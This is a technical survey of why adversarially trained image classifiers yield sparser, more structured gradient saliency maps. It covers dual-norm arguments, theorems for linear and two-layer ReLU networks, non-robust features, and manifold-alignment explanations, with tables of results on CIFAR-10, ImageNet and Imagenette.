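Adversarial training tends to make saliency maps sparser, as Bhusal and colleagues found on three datasets. The usual explanation is that if the norm bound lets an attacker change every pixel by up to ε, every non-zero entry of the gradient helps the attack, so training favours gradients with a small sum of absolute values.

### A linear classifier under three kinds of attack

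For a linear classifier with labels y = +1 or −1, the margin of an example is y·⟨w, x⟩, which is positive if the classifier is right. An attack of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of w. The table compares two weight vectors on the input (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), labeled +1.

| Attack with ε = 0.3 | Margin with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) | Margin with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
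| None | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| ℓ2 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| ℓ1 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

The dense weights have an ℓ1 norm of 2 and the sparse weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1, so an ℓ∞ attack reduces the dense weights' margin by twice as much. Under this attack, the sparse weights have the larger margin once ε exceeds 0.25. Both vectors have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so an ℓ2 attack reduces both margins equally, and the dense weights still have the larger one. An ℓ1 attack reduces the dense weights' margin by less, which increases the difference between the two margins.

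Under an ℓ∞ attack, feature i contributes at most |wᵢ|·(|xᵢ| − ε) to the margin, so putting weight on a feature no larger than ε cannot help. Among weights of length 1, those that give this input the largest attacked margin are proportional to x after each entry has moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. With ε = 0.3 they are proportional to (0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and give an attacked margin of 0.78. With ε = 0.5 only the first weight is nonzero, so ℓ∞ attacks favour sparsity in this example. Under ℓ2 attacks the best weights are proportional to x itself, whatever the value of ε, so the saliency map is perfectly aligned with the input.

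The lasso, a linear regression with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, produces this kind of shrinkage too. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that ℓ∞ attacks lead to sparse solutions and that ℓ2 attacks resemble ridge regression, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm. Ribeiro (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, shows that adversarial training can be equivalent to either method if there are more data points than parameters, the inputs are symmetrically distributed around zero and ε has a suitable value. With more parameters than data points, adversarial training instead finds the smallest weights that fit the data exactly for every ε below a threshold, so strengthening the attack within that range does not make the weights sparser.

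### Which weights shrink during training

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analyse the training of a one-layer classifier. They shift each feature so that its average is aᵢ for the class +1 and −aᵢ for the class −1, and they call |aᵢ| the feature's strength. The loss must be a convex, non-decreasing function g of −y·⟨w, x⟩, as the logistic loss is. The worst ℓ∞ attack then gives a loss of

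g(ε‖w‖₁ − y·⟨w, x⟩).

Their main theorem concerns a single step of stochastic gradient descent on a randomly drawn, attacked example. Suppose that feature i is independent of the other features given the label, and that its weight is not zero. With a learning rate of 1, the expected change in the size of wᵢ is at most

ḡ·(sign(wᵢ)·aᵢ − ε),

where ḡ is the average slope of g at the attacked examples. On average, then, the weight of any feature weaker than ε shrinks, whatever its sign. The threshold is the same as in the worked example, with the feature's strength in place of its value. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features have a strength of 0.03 and the strong one has a strength of 0.9, so an attack of size 0.06 pushes the weak features' weights towards zero and lets the strong one's grow.

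The theorem describes only one expected training step. If wᵢ is zero, the expected step is ḡ·aᵢ, which moves it away from zero, so the weights of weak features tend to hover near zero. Neighbouring pixels also fail the independence condition, and for a group of dependent features the theorem bounds only a weighted average of the changes in their weights. If the whole image is one such group, the bound limits how fast the weight vector can lengthen but does not determine which weights shrink.

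For a one-layer model, sparse weights lead directly to sparse maps, because integrated gradients gives each feature a share of the output change proportional to wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where x′ is the baseline. Chalasani and colleagues also prove that the adversarial loss equals the ordinary loss plus the largest ℓ1 norm of an integrated-gradients map of the loss between x and an attacked input. At the worst attacked input, this added term equals the rise in the loss, so the theorem restates the adversarial loss in terms of attributions. They interpret the result as training for stable explanations, although the added term does not compare two maps.

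The experiments compare adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The table shows how much each method changes the Gini index of integrated-gradients maps relative to ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Data | Model | ℓ∞ adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (tabular) | Logistic regression | +0.06 (2.5%) | +0.06 (2.6%) |
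| Spambase (tabular) | Logistic regression | +0.17 (0.9%) | +0.15 (0.1%) |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | +0.06 (0.8%) | +0.004 (0.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional network | +0.06 (4.7%) | +0.008 (3.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | +0.081 (0.57%) | +0.022 (1.51%) |

In logistic regression, the gradient is a multiple of the weight vector, and the weight penalty and adversarial training make it sparse about equally well. In the networks, the weight penalty has little effect on the maps. Each entry of a deep network's gradient is a sum of products of weights over many paths, so many entries can be non-zero even if most weights are tiny. Explaining the networks' sparse maps therefore requires looking at how adversarial training changes the gradient.

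### From weights to gradients

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, make the connection through the first-order approximation introduced earlier, in which an attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. If training uses the average of the clean loss and the attacked loss, then for small ε it minimises

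L(x, y; θ) + (ε/2)·(dual norm of ∇ₓL).

An ℓ∞ attack therefore corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, as it does for the weights of a linear classifier. The ℓ1 penalty produces sparsity because it pushes small entries toward zero as strongly as large ones, whereas a squared ℓ2 penalty pushes less as an entry approaches zero.

They tested the approximation on CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional layers, trained with gradient penalties, one-step attacks or PGD. After they rescaled ε to make the norms comparable, each penalty and its matching attack gave nearly the same gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy. Their test attacks changed pixels by only 0.5% of the brightness range. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used attacks about three times as large on ImageNet, and their ReLU network needed real adversarial training. The approximation therefore probably gets worse as ε grows.

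The same paper explains why dense gradients make classifiers especially vulnerable on large images. In a randomly initialised ReLU network with d inputs, the ℓ2 norm of a class score's gradient does not depend on d. The gradient's entries are typically about 1/√d in size, so its ℓ1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, is about √d. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and should therefore multiply the ℓ1 norm by 8. In trained networks, the ℓ1 norm did grow in proportion to √d, but strong PGD training removed this dependence.

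One result from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues seems to contradict the sparsity explanation. Across all their training methods, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient was almost exactly proportional to the average ℓ2 norm, and they conclude that the choice of norm does not matter. The Hoyer index depends on the ratio of these two norms, so if that ratio were the same after ℓ∞ training as after ℓ2 training, neither would make gradients sparser than the other.

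### A theorem for two-layer ReLU networks

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result about what training selects. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units:

f(x) = b₀ + Σₖ aₖ·ReLU(⟨wₖ, x⟩ + bₖ).

Their training objective for n examples has three parts:

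average loss + average shift + λ·½·Σₖ(aₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²).

The shift of an example is the most a perturbation of size at most ε can move its score in the wrong direction, which is up for label 0 and down for label 1. The last part is ordinary weight decay, excluding the biases.

The average shift divided by ε is called the nonlocal total variation. As ε goes to zero, it approaches the total variation, which is the average over the data of the gradient's dual norm. In the example network, under ℓ∞ attacks, an input below the border contributes 0.1 to this average and an input above it contributes 4.1.

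The theorem also requires a measure of complexity that does not depend on which network computes the function. This measure is the Barron seminorm [f], the lowest weight-decay penalty among all networks, including infinitely wide ones, that compute f up to a constant. A linear function ⟨w, x⟩ + b has a seminorm of ‖w‖₂. The function computed by the example network has a seminorm of at most 4.1, since one unit can supply the linear term with a penalty of 0.1 and the other unit adds a penalty of 4.

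The theorem lets the amount of data grow while ε and λ shrink, at rates that satisfy

(log n)^1.5 / (ε√n) → 0, 1/(ε√m) → 0 and λ/ε → α,

where α is positive and finite. One permitted choice is m = n with ε = λ = n^(−1/3). The loss must not change too fast with the score, constant classifiers with very high or very low scores must do worse than the best one, and the data must have a continuous density in each class and a positive total density everywhere in a bounded domain. Some function with a finite Barron seminorm must also attain the lowest possible expected loss.

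Under these conditions, with probability 1, any sequence of minimisers has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier, meaning a function with the lowest expected loss. Among all Bayes classifiers with a finite seminorm, the limit has the smallest value of

(average dual norm of ∇f) + α·[f].

For ℓ∞ attacks, this is the average ℓ1 norm of the saliency map plus a complexity term.

The proof subtracts the lowest expected loss from the objective and divides the result by ε. This leaves the excess loss divided by ε, plus the total variation and the complexity term. As ε goes to zero, the first term diverges unless the excess loss vanishes, so the limit must be a Bayes classifier, and the other two terms determine which one. The first rate keeps the sampling error small even after the division by ε, and the second does the same for the error of approximating a function with m units. The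 third keeps the weights bounded, which Lunk and colleagues use to obtain a convergent subsequence.

### How far the theorem reaches

The limit explains sparse maps only if there are several Bayes classifiers to choose from, and the theorem's conditions leave little choice. Because the density is positive everywhere, the expected cross-entropy is strictly convex in the score at every input, so at most one function minimises it and the gradient terms do not affect the limit. With the absolute error |f − y|, the best score is 1 wherever label 1 is more likely and 0 wherever label 0 is. A ReLU network's score is continuous, so an optimal function exists only if a strip of inputs with equally likely labels separates these regions. Optimal functions can differ only within such strips.

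Real adversarial training uses a fixed ε, at which the penalty competes with the fit to the data, as it did in the worked example with four features. The loss of clean accuracy in many of the experiments is a sign of this competition. The theorem's rates also take effect very slowly. With the permitted choice above, the first expression, which has to vanish, is 6.0 for 10,000 examples and still 5.1 for a million. (The theorem leaves the constants open, so these values do not measure an error.)

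The objective is a substitute for adversarial training. With the absolute error, the two agree exactly if the score stays between 0 and 1 throughout the attacked ball, but a two-layer network does not guarantee this. With the logistic loss, they can differ substantially. For the example network at (1, 0) and an ℓ2 attack with ε = 1, the substitute penalises the whole shift in the score, 2.0, while adversarial training penalises only the resulting rise in the loss, 0.95. The gap is largest for confident, correct predictions, where the logistic loss is nearly flat. Lunk and colleagues expect true adversarial training to penalise the gradient of the loss rather than that of the score.

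The theorem also requires a global minimiser, or a solution whose objective exceeds the minimum by much less than ε. Gradient descent does not guarantee either.

The theorem shows that the functions converge, but a saliency map is a gradient, and convergence of functions does not generally imply convergence of their gradients. For example, sin(kx)/k converges to zero as k grows, but its slope continues to oscillate between −1 and 1. Weight decay rules out such behaviour here, because a ReLU network needs weights with a total penalty proportional to k to reproduce these oscillations. Bounding the weights also bounds the total size of the jumps in the gradient, and a standard compactness theorem then implies that the gradients converge on average over the inputs. The saliency map at any single input may still differ from the limit.

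A small average ℓ1 norm also does not guarantee a sparse gradient at each input. In the two-dimensional test data of Lunk and colleagues, both labels are equally likely inside a central square with sides of length 1, and the decision boundary has to cross the square between opposite corners. Each piece of boundary contributes its length times the ℓ1 norm of its unit normal. The diagonal has length √2 and a normal with ℓ1 norm √2, so it contributes 2. If the data are evenly spread, a boundary along two sides of the square contributes the same total, 1 + 1, as does every staircase in between. The Barron seminorm measures weights by their Euclidean length, so it does not depend on whether they align with the axes either.

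The trained boundaries contained pieces parallel to the axes under ℓ∞ attacks and were roughly diagonal under ℓ2 attacks. The limit predicts the diagonal for ℓ2, which is the shortest path. It allows the axis-parallel pieces for ℓ∞ but does not require them.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lunk and colleagues measured the gradients of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds for each attack size, and of pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. As the ℓ∞ attack size used in training increased, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell and a larger share of its entries lay below fixed thresholds. Even the smallest attack sizes had this effect, and at those sizes clean accuracy was close to that of ordinary training.

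Counting the entries below a fixed threshold cannot distinguish a sparser gradient from a shorter one, because dividing every entry by 10 also puts more of them below the threshold. The Hoyer index does not depend on the gradient's length, and it rose with the attack size on both datasets. The gradients were only approximately sparse. In a ResNet-50 trained with ε = 1/255, most entries were extremely small, but very few were exactly zero.

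In another experiment, closer to the theorem's setting, Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer index of the networks' maps was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the substitute objective. Gaussian noise of the same dimension would have an index of about 0.21, so the robust networks' maps are sparser than the ordinary networks' but far from sparse in absolute terms.

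These figures also help reconcile the results with those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. For an image with 3,072 values, a rise in the Hoyer index from 0.12 to 0.20 lowers the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm by only 9%, which is easy to miss in a plot of average norms that cover a wide range.

Training with ℓ2 attacks instead tests the role of the norm most directly. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this improved robustness and lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, but the Hoyer index hardly changed, falling slightly as ε grew. Stronger weight decay also barely affected the index. Gradients were thus smaller with both kinds of attack but sparser only with ℓ∞ attacks, as the dual-norm argument predicts.

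### Choosing the attack to shape the map

If the shape of the attack determines the penalty on the gradient, one can design an attack to produce a desired kind of map. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, do this by letting the attacker maximise the loss minus a cost h(r) of the perturbation r. To first order, the attacked loss is then

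L(x, y; θ) + h*(∇ₓL), where h*(z) = max over r of ⟨r, z⟩ − h(r).

The function h* is the Fenchel conjugate of h. If h is 0 inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε and infinite outside it, h* is ε times the ℓ1 norm. One can also choose the penalty h* first and derive the h that produces it.

They derive two alternatives the same way. The first limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation in each patch of the image, which penalises the sum of the gradient's ℓ2 lengths in those patches. This favours maps with few active patches, but not sparsity within a patch. The second gives an elastic-net penalty on the gradient, which is ε₁ times its ℓ1 norm plus ε₂ times its squared ℓ2 norm. The one-step ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by the full ε, however small its gradient, and the one-step elastic-net attack adds a step of 2ε₂ times the gradient.

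The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, while the maps show the gradient of the true class's probability p. Gong, Dou and Farnia give the loss gradient as −p·∇p, but for cross-entropy it is −∇p/p. The mistake makes little difference to their argument because it relies on examples the network fits well, where p is close to 1 and both expressions are close to −∇p.

The table gives results for an EfficientNet-B0 on Imagenette. DiffROAR tests faithfulness by comparing how much a retrained network can still learn without the lowest-ranked pixels and without the highest-ranked pixels. Higher values are better.

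| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 62.0% | 2.12% | 84.1% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 50.1% | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| Patches, ε = 1.00 | 52.7% | 0.40% | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.4% | 3.24% | 87.7% |

The ℓ∞ network with ε = 0.05 and the patch network with ε = 1.00 have almost the same accuracy, but their Gini indices are 62.0% and 52.7%. The type of attack therefore affects pixel-level sparsity even when accuracy is similar. The sparsest maps are not the most faithful by DiffROAR. Among the ℓ∞ networks, the DiffROAR score is highest for the weakest attack and falls as the maps become sparser.

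Gong, Dou and Farnia also trained a network on images with Gaussian noise. The network's attribution maps were less grainy than those from ordinary training but looked much worse than those from adversarial training, so the direction of the perturbations matters, not only their presence.

Adding the same norm penalties directly to the training objective did not produce structured maps, although to first order this is equivalent to adversarial training. Gong, Dou and Farnia attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimising such an objective. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' explanation for ReLU networks probably does not apply here, because EfficientNet normally uses a smooth activation. By the dual-norm argument, a small attack penalises the dual norm of the gradient, but training with that penalty directly is not guaranteed to reach the same network.

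Their last experiment uses photographs of 200 kinds of birds, with maps of where experts looked when they identified the bird. The perturbation was strongest where the experts did not look, which penalised large gradients there, and reversed direction where they looked most, which rewarded large gradients. As ε rose from 0 to 5, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map increased from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. With plain ℓ2 adversarial training over the same range, the overlap fell to 31.8%. The shape of the perturbation clearly influences the map, but the weighted version is partly supervised training on gaze data, since a perturbation that lowers the loss at some pixels is no longer an attack.

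### Clear maps without sparsity

The dual-norm argument does not explain why ℓ2-trained networks also have clear maps. Wang and colleagues found that ℓ2 training concentrated the attribution on the object, but training against an ℓ2 attack does not favour a few large gradient entries over many small ones. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, describes a finding that ℓ2-trained networks emphasise the important features better, while ℓ∞-trained networks are better at identifying the unimportant ones. The result for ℓ∞-trained networks fits the argument, since training against an ℓ∞ attack penalises responses to weak features.

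Even for ℓ∞ training, the ℓ1 penalty alone cannot concentrate the scores on the object, because it does not depend on their position in the image. In the linear theorem of Chalasani and colleagues, the strength of each feature in the data determines whether its weight survives. For deep networks, neither the first-order argument nor the theorem of Lunk and colleagues identifies which features survive.

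The difference between ordinary and ℓ∞-trained networks is easier to see in saliency maps for the wrong class. Lunk and colleagues computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The ordinary network's maps looked like noise, while those of the ℓ∞-trained networks were sparser and had visible structure. Since the photograph contained neither object, this structure must come from what the networks learned about images in general, which may also be why clear maps appear under both norms.

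## Gradients that follow the structure of the data

Several papers trace the structure in robust networks' gradient maps to the training data rather than to the position of the decision boundary. They point either to patterns in the data that predict the label or to the shape of the set of realistic images.

### Features that survive an attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any function φ of the input a feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y = +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·φ(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of

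min over allowed r of y·φ(x + r)

is also positive, so that the feature still predicts the label after the worst perturbation of each input. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. The weak features in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues are non-robust in this sense.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary networks rely on non-robust features because these features predict the label, and that attacks work by reversing them. To test this, they perturbed CIFAR-10 images slightly until a standard network assigned each one to a target class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. When the targets were random, a new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for the original training set and 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 43.7% when all images from the same class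 were given the same wrong target. In this version the robust features point to the wrong class, so small remnants of them cannot explain the accuracy.

They also built a training set from robust features. For each original training image, they took an unrelated image and changed its pixels until it produced the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of a robust network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial robustness. When they built the images using a standard network instead, training on them gave good accuracy but almost no robustness.

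If standard networks use patterns that people can't see, their grainy saliency maps may accurately reflect how the networks work. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such networks cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people.

A model with two Gaussian classes makes the connection to gradients precise. The classes have means μ and −μ and a common covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier takes the sign of ⟨Σ⁻¹μ, x⟩, so its saliency map is Σ⁻¹μ, which gives large scores to features with little variance even if the class means barely differ there. In a slightly relaxed version of ℓ2 adversarial training, μ stays the same and Σ becomes

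½Σ + (1/λ)·I + (Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)^½,

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the attack gets stronger.

For example, suppose μ = (1, 0.1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. The standard gradient is (1, 10), which is 79 degrees from μ. With λ = 10, the robust gradient is proportional to (0.84, 0.73), which is only 35 degrees from μ. Ilyas and colleagues' theorem uses the least favourable μ for each classifier, and for this covariance the angle in that case falls from 79 to 53 degrees. This helps explain the clear maps of ℓ2-trained networks, which the sparsity argument leaves unexplained. But the classifier is linear, so its map is the same for every input, and the model cannot explain why a map follows the object in a particular photograph.

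Non-robust features may not account for every adversarial example. Even Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran's construction of adversarial examples that do not use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, on the grounds that if they are as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The grain in a standard network's map could therefore come from predictive patterns, from accidents of the weights, or from both.

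### Adding one function to every class score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities, the loss, and every decision unchanged, whatever g is. However, it adds ∇g to each saliency map. For example, if v is a drawing of a cat, adding 1,000·⟨v, x⟩ to every score makes the map of every class look like the cat. In a network with one hidden layer, two extra ReLU units are enough to add this term.

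The argument applies to gradients of single class scores, but not to the gradient of the difference between two scores or the gradient of the loss. Tsipras and colleagues plotted loss gradients when they reported the clearer maps. Loss gradients have a different weakness, because a rapid wave too small to affect the loss noticeably can still change its gradient a great deal, as in the earlier sine examples.

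*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the argument to justify guiding an image generator with a robust classifier, saying that adversarial training makes gradients resistant to arbitrary manipulation. But adding g to every score also leaves the loss on attacked images unchanged, so adversarial training does not determine the gradients of individual scores either.

Srinivas and Fleuret then ask why these gradients have any structure. They interpret exp(fᵢ(x)), divided by a constant Z, as the joint probability density of image x and class i. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax probabilities, and the saliency map becomes

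∇fᵢ(x) = ∇ log p(x | i),

the direction in which x becomes more probable as an image of class i. This density gradient is what a diffusion model estimates. (The interpretation needs a finite Z. The example network has none over the whole plane, because its score grows without limit in x1, but images have bounded pixel values.) Their hypothesis is that saliency maps look structured to the extent that this implicit density matches the real distribution of images.

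They tested it by changing the match. Score matching is a method of fitting a density through its gradient, and here it minimises the average of

trace(∇²fᵢ) + ½‖∇fᵢ‖².

The trace is zero inside the linear regions of a ReLU network, so they used softplus units with β = 10. They trained an "anti-score-matching" network to increase the trace instead. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. For the last column, they generated images by following each network's gradients and measured how often an independent classifier recognised the intended class.

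| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Score matching and the gradient penalty also gave visibly clearer maps, and anti-score-matching gave the noisiest. These results point in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the gradient penalty, which has no term for fitting a density, did better than score matching. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why. They also found that the ordinary network assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit density is a poor model of the data.

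They also replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value and measured accuracy. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when the pixels were ranked by maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than when they were ranked by its own map. A map can therefore do well on this test because it describes the images well, even if it comes from a different model.

### Robustness off the manifold

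In their paper on perceptually aligned gradients, Srinivas and colleagues use geometry to explain the clearer maps. They assume that realistic images form a manifold, a k-dimensional curved surface in the d-dimensional space of pixel values. The tangent space at an image x contains the directions in which x can change while staying realistic, to first order. Let P be the projection onto this space and let u be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The part of the noise that leaves the manifold is u_off = u − Pu.

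A model f is off-manifold robust with ratio ρ if

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ.

Its gradient g is on-manifold aligned with ratio ρ if

‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ.

Their first theorem is that the two conditions are equivalent as σ goes to zero. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ⟨g, u⟩, whose mean square is σ²‖g‖². Only the part of g perpendicular to the tangent space, g − Pg, contributes to ⟨g, u_off⟩, so the numerator of the first ratio is about σ²‖g − Pg‖². The σ² factors cancel, which leaves the second ratio.

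This step is close to a definition because it only restates a property of the gradient as a property of the network's response to tiny perturbations. It doesn't explain why a network would have either property.

For a ReLU network, the translation holds only while the noise stays inside the linear region. Suppose all realistic inputs to the example network have x2 = 0. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0.1, 0), which lies along this line, so ρ is 0 for very small noise. With σ = 0.5, enough of the noise crosses the border at x2 = 0.5 to raise the first ratio to 0.99. The direction to the nearest decision boundary is also almost perpendicular to the manifold. A gradient can therefore align perfectly with the data while moderate off-manifold perturbations dominate the output.

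### The gradient of an optimal classifier

The next step identifies a classifier whose gradient should follow the data. A Bayes-optimal classifier returns the true class probabilities p(i | x). If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x)·∇ log p(x | j).

If the density gradients of all classes lie in the tangent space, so does this combination of them.

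Srinivas and colleagues make a stronger claim by separating the signal from the distractor. When a classifier has to tell cats from dogs in random surroundings, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels such that the remaining pixels are statistically independent of the label. Realistic variation of the signal pixels forms the signal manifold. Their second theorem states that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on this manifold. In the proof, the distractor contributes the same term to every class's density gradient, and this term cancels because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1.

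The theorem depends on more than its statement suggests. Class densities are zero off a thin data manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues replace them with slightly noisy versions that exist everywhere. They then treat the density gradients as tangent to the manifold by definition, but this can fail if the classes lie on different manifolds. For example, if positive examples are spread evenly along the line x2 = 0 and negative ones along x2 = 1, and Gaussian noise is added, the optimal classifier's gradient is perpendicular to both lines.

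The cancellation also requires the distractor to be independent of the signal within each class, which independence from the label does not guarantee. Suppose the first feature is y + n and the second is n, where y is the label and n is the brightness of the scene. The second feature is independent of the label, so it is a distractor by definition. But the best classifier subtracts it from the first feature to remove the effect of brightness, so the classifier's gradient is proportional to (1, −1) and is nonzero for the distractor.

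Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that some datasets have no distractor. The background of an MNIST digit is always zero, and in a large dataset with varied classes, the background often helps to predict the class. In such cases, the theorem implies only that the gradient follows the data manifold, and the gradient may highlight nearly the whole image.

They also hypothesize that people perceive gradients as aligned exactly when the gradients lie on the signal manifold. Only experiments can support this hypothesis, which connects the theorem to human perception.

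### Why robust training might have this effect

Robust training is not Bayes-optimal, and common methods penalise sensitivity equally in all directions. The explanation therefore also depends on the hypothesis that robust training makes networks less sensitive specifically to perturbations off the signal manifold. Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments for this hypothesis but state that they have no rigorous theory.

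The first argument splits the gradient penalty into two parts:

‖g‖² = ‖Pg‖² + ‖g − Pg‖².

The training images lie on the manifold, so the classification loss depends only on the network's values there. Training can therefore reduce the off-manifold part of the gradient without raising this loss. It cannot do the same for the on-manifold part, because the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to separate the classes. This argument assumes that training can adjust the two parts independently. If the argument is right, any gain in on-manifold robustness will reduce accuracy. Because the argument is about the data manifold, it supports the hypothesis about the signal manifold only where the two coincide.

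The second argument uses linear models. With squared error and weight decay, the best weight vector is a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs lie in a subspace, the weights do too, and a perturbation perpendicular to the subspace has no effect on the model's output. Without weight decay, the model may still respond to such a perturbation, because each step of gradient descent only adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

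*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained on data from a linear subspace has a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace, and that the gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions. Ordinary training can therefore leave networks sensitive to unrealistic changes in the input. Together with the linear argument, this result suggests that a penalty on the gradient removes sensitivity that ordinary training does nothing to remove.

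Srinivas and colleagues also argue that a linear model gives zero weight to any feature uncorrelated with the label. But in the brightness example, the second feature is uncorrelated with the label and still has a weight as large as the first feature's.

### Similarity rises and then falls

In the main experiments, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds per setting. They used a gradient penalty, Gaussian noise or ℓ2 adversarial attacks during training, each at many strengths. To estimate the tangent space at each image, they trained an autoencoder, which compresses images into 128 features and reconstructs them. They then perturbed each image by a fixed length, either along the tangent space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

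LPIPS measured how similar the maps were to a diffusion model's density gradient by passing both images through another trained network and comparing its internal responses. All three training methods went through the same regimes as robustness increased.

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the density gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, then rising |
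| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Roughly constant | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Falls further | Falls | Drops sharply | Falls |

The drop in accuracy began where on-manifold sensitivity started to fall, as expected from the first argument. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, similarity also rose and then fell. So more robustness does not always give clearer maps, and comparing one standard network with one robust network cannot reveal the peak. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a classifier should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one, because it would have to ignore changes that affect the true class.

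The sensitivity curves are easy to misread because the two spaces differ so much in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which leaves 2,944 dimensions off the manifold. If perturbations of equal length have equal effects in both spaces, 96% of the gradient's squared length still lies off the manifold, as it would for a random vector. For half of the squared length to lie on the manifold, the network must respond about 4.8 times as strongly to on-manifold perturbations as to off-manifold perturbations of the same length. When off-manifold sensitivity first falls below on-manifold sensitivity, the gradient is therefore only beginning to align with the manifold better than chance.

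The similarity measure is also only an indirect test of the signal manifold, because a density gradient includes the distractor, which cancels only in the optimal classifier's gradient. On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten class scores and compared the sum with a diffusion model trained without class labels. This sum differs from the gradient of the network's implicit density for images of any class, which weights each class's gradient by its probability. Adding a function g to every score would change the summed gradient by 10∇g without changing any prediction. Srinivas and colleagues got qualitatively the same results with the gradient of the predicted class's score and a diffusion model that uses labels, but adding g would shift that gradient too.

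The experiments therefore show that robust training makes the score gradients resemble the data in structure. They are weaker evidence that this structure describes how the network separates the classes. The most direct evidence about distractors comes from a dataset of digits with an added letter, where the robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit.

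### Training for aligned gradients

If following the data makes a network robust, it should be possible to get robustness by training the gradient alone. Noack and colleagues had tried this with target maps from robust networks, which leaves open whether the robustness came from the teacher. Ganz and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their targets from images and diffusion models, and they train only on unperturbed images. They add to the ordinary loss

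λ·Σᵢ (1 − cos(∇fᵢ(x), tᵢ(x))),

where tᵢ(x) is the target direction for class i. The penalty depends on the gradient's direction and not its length.

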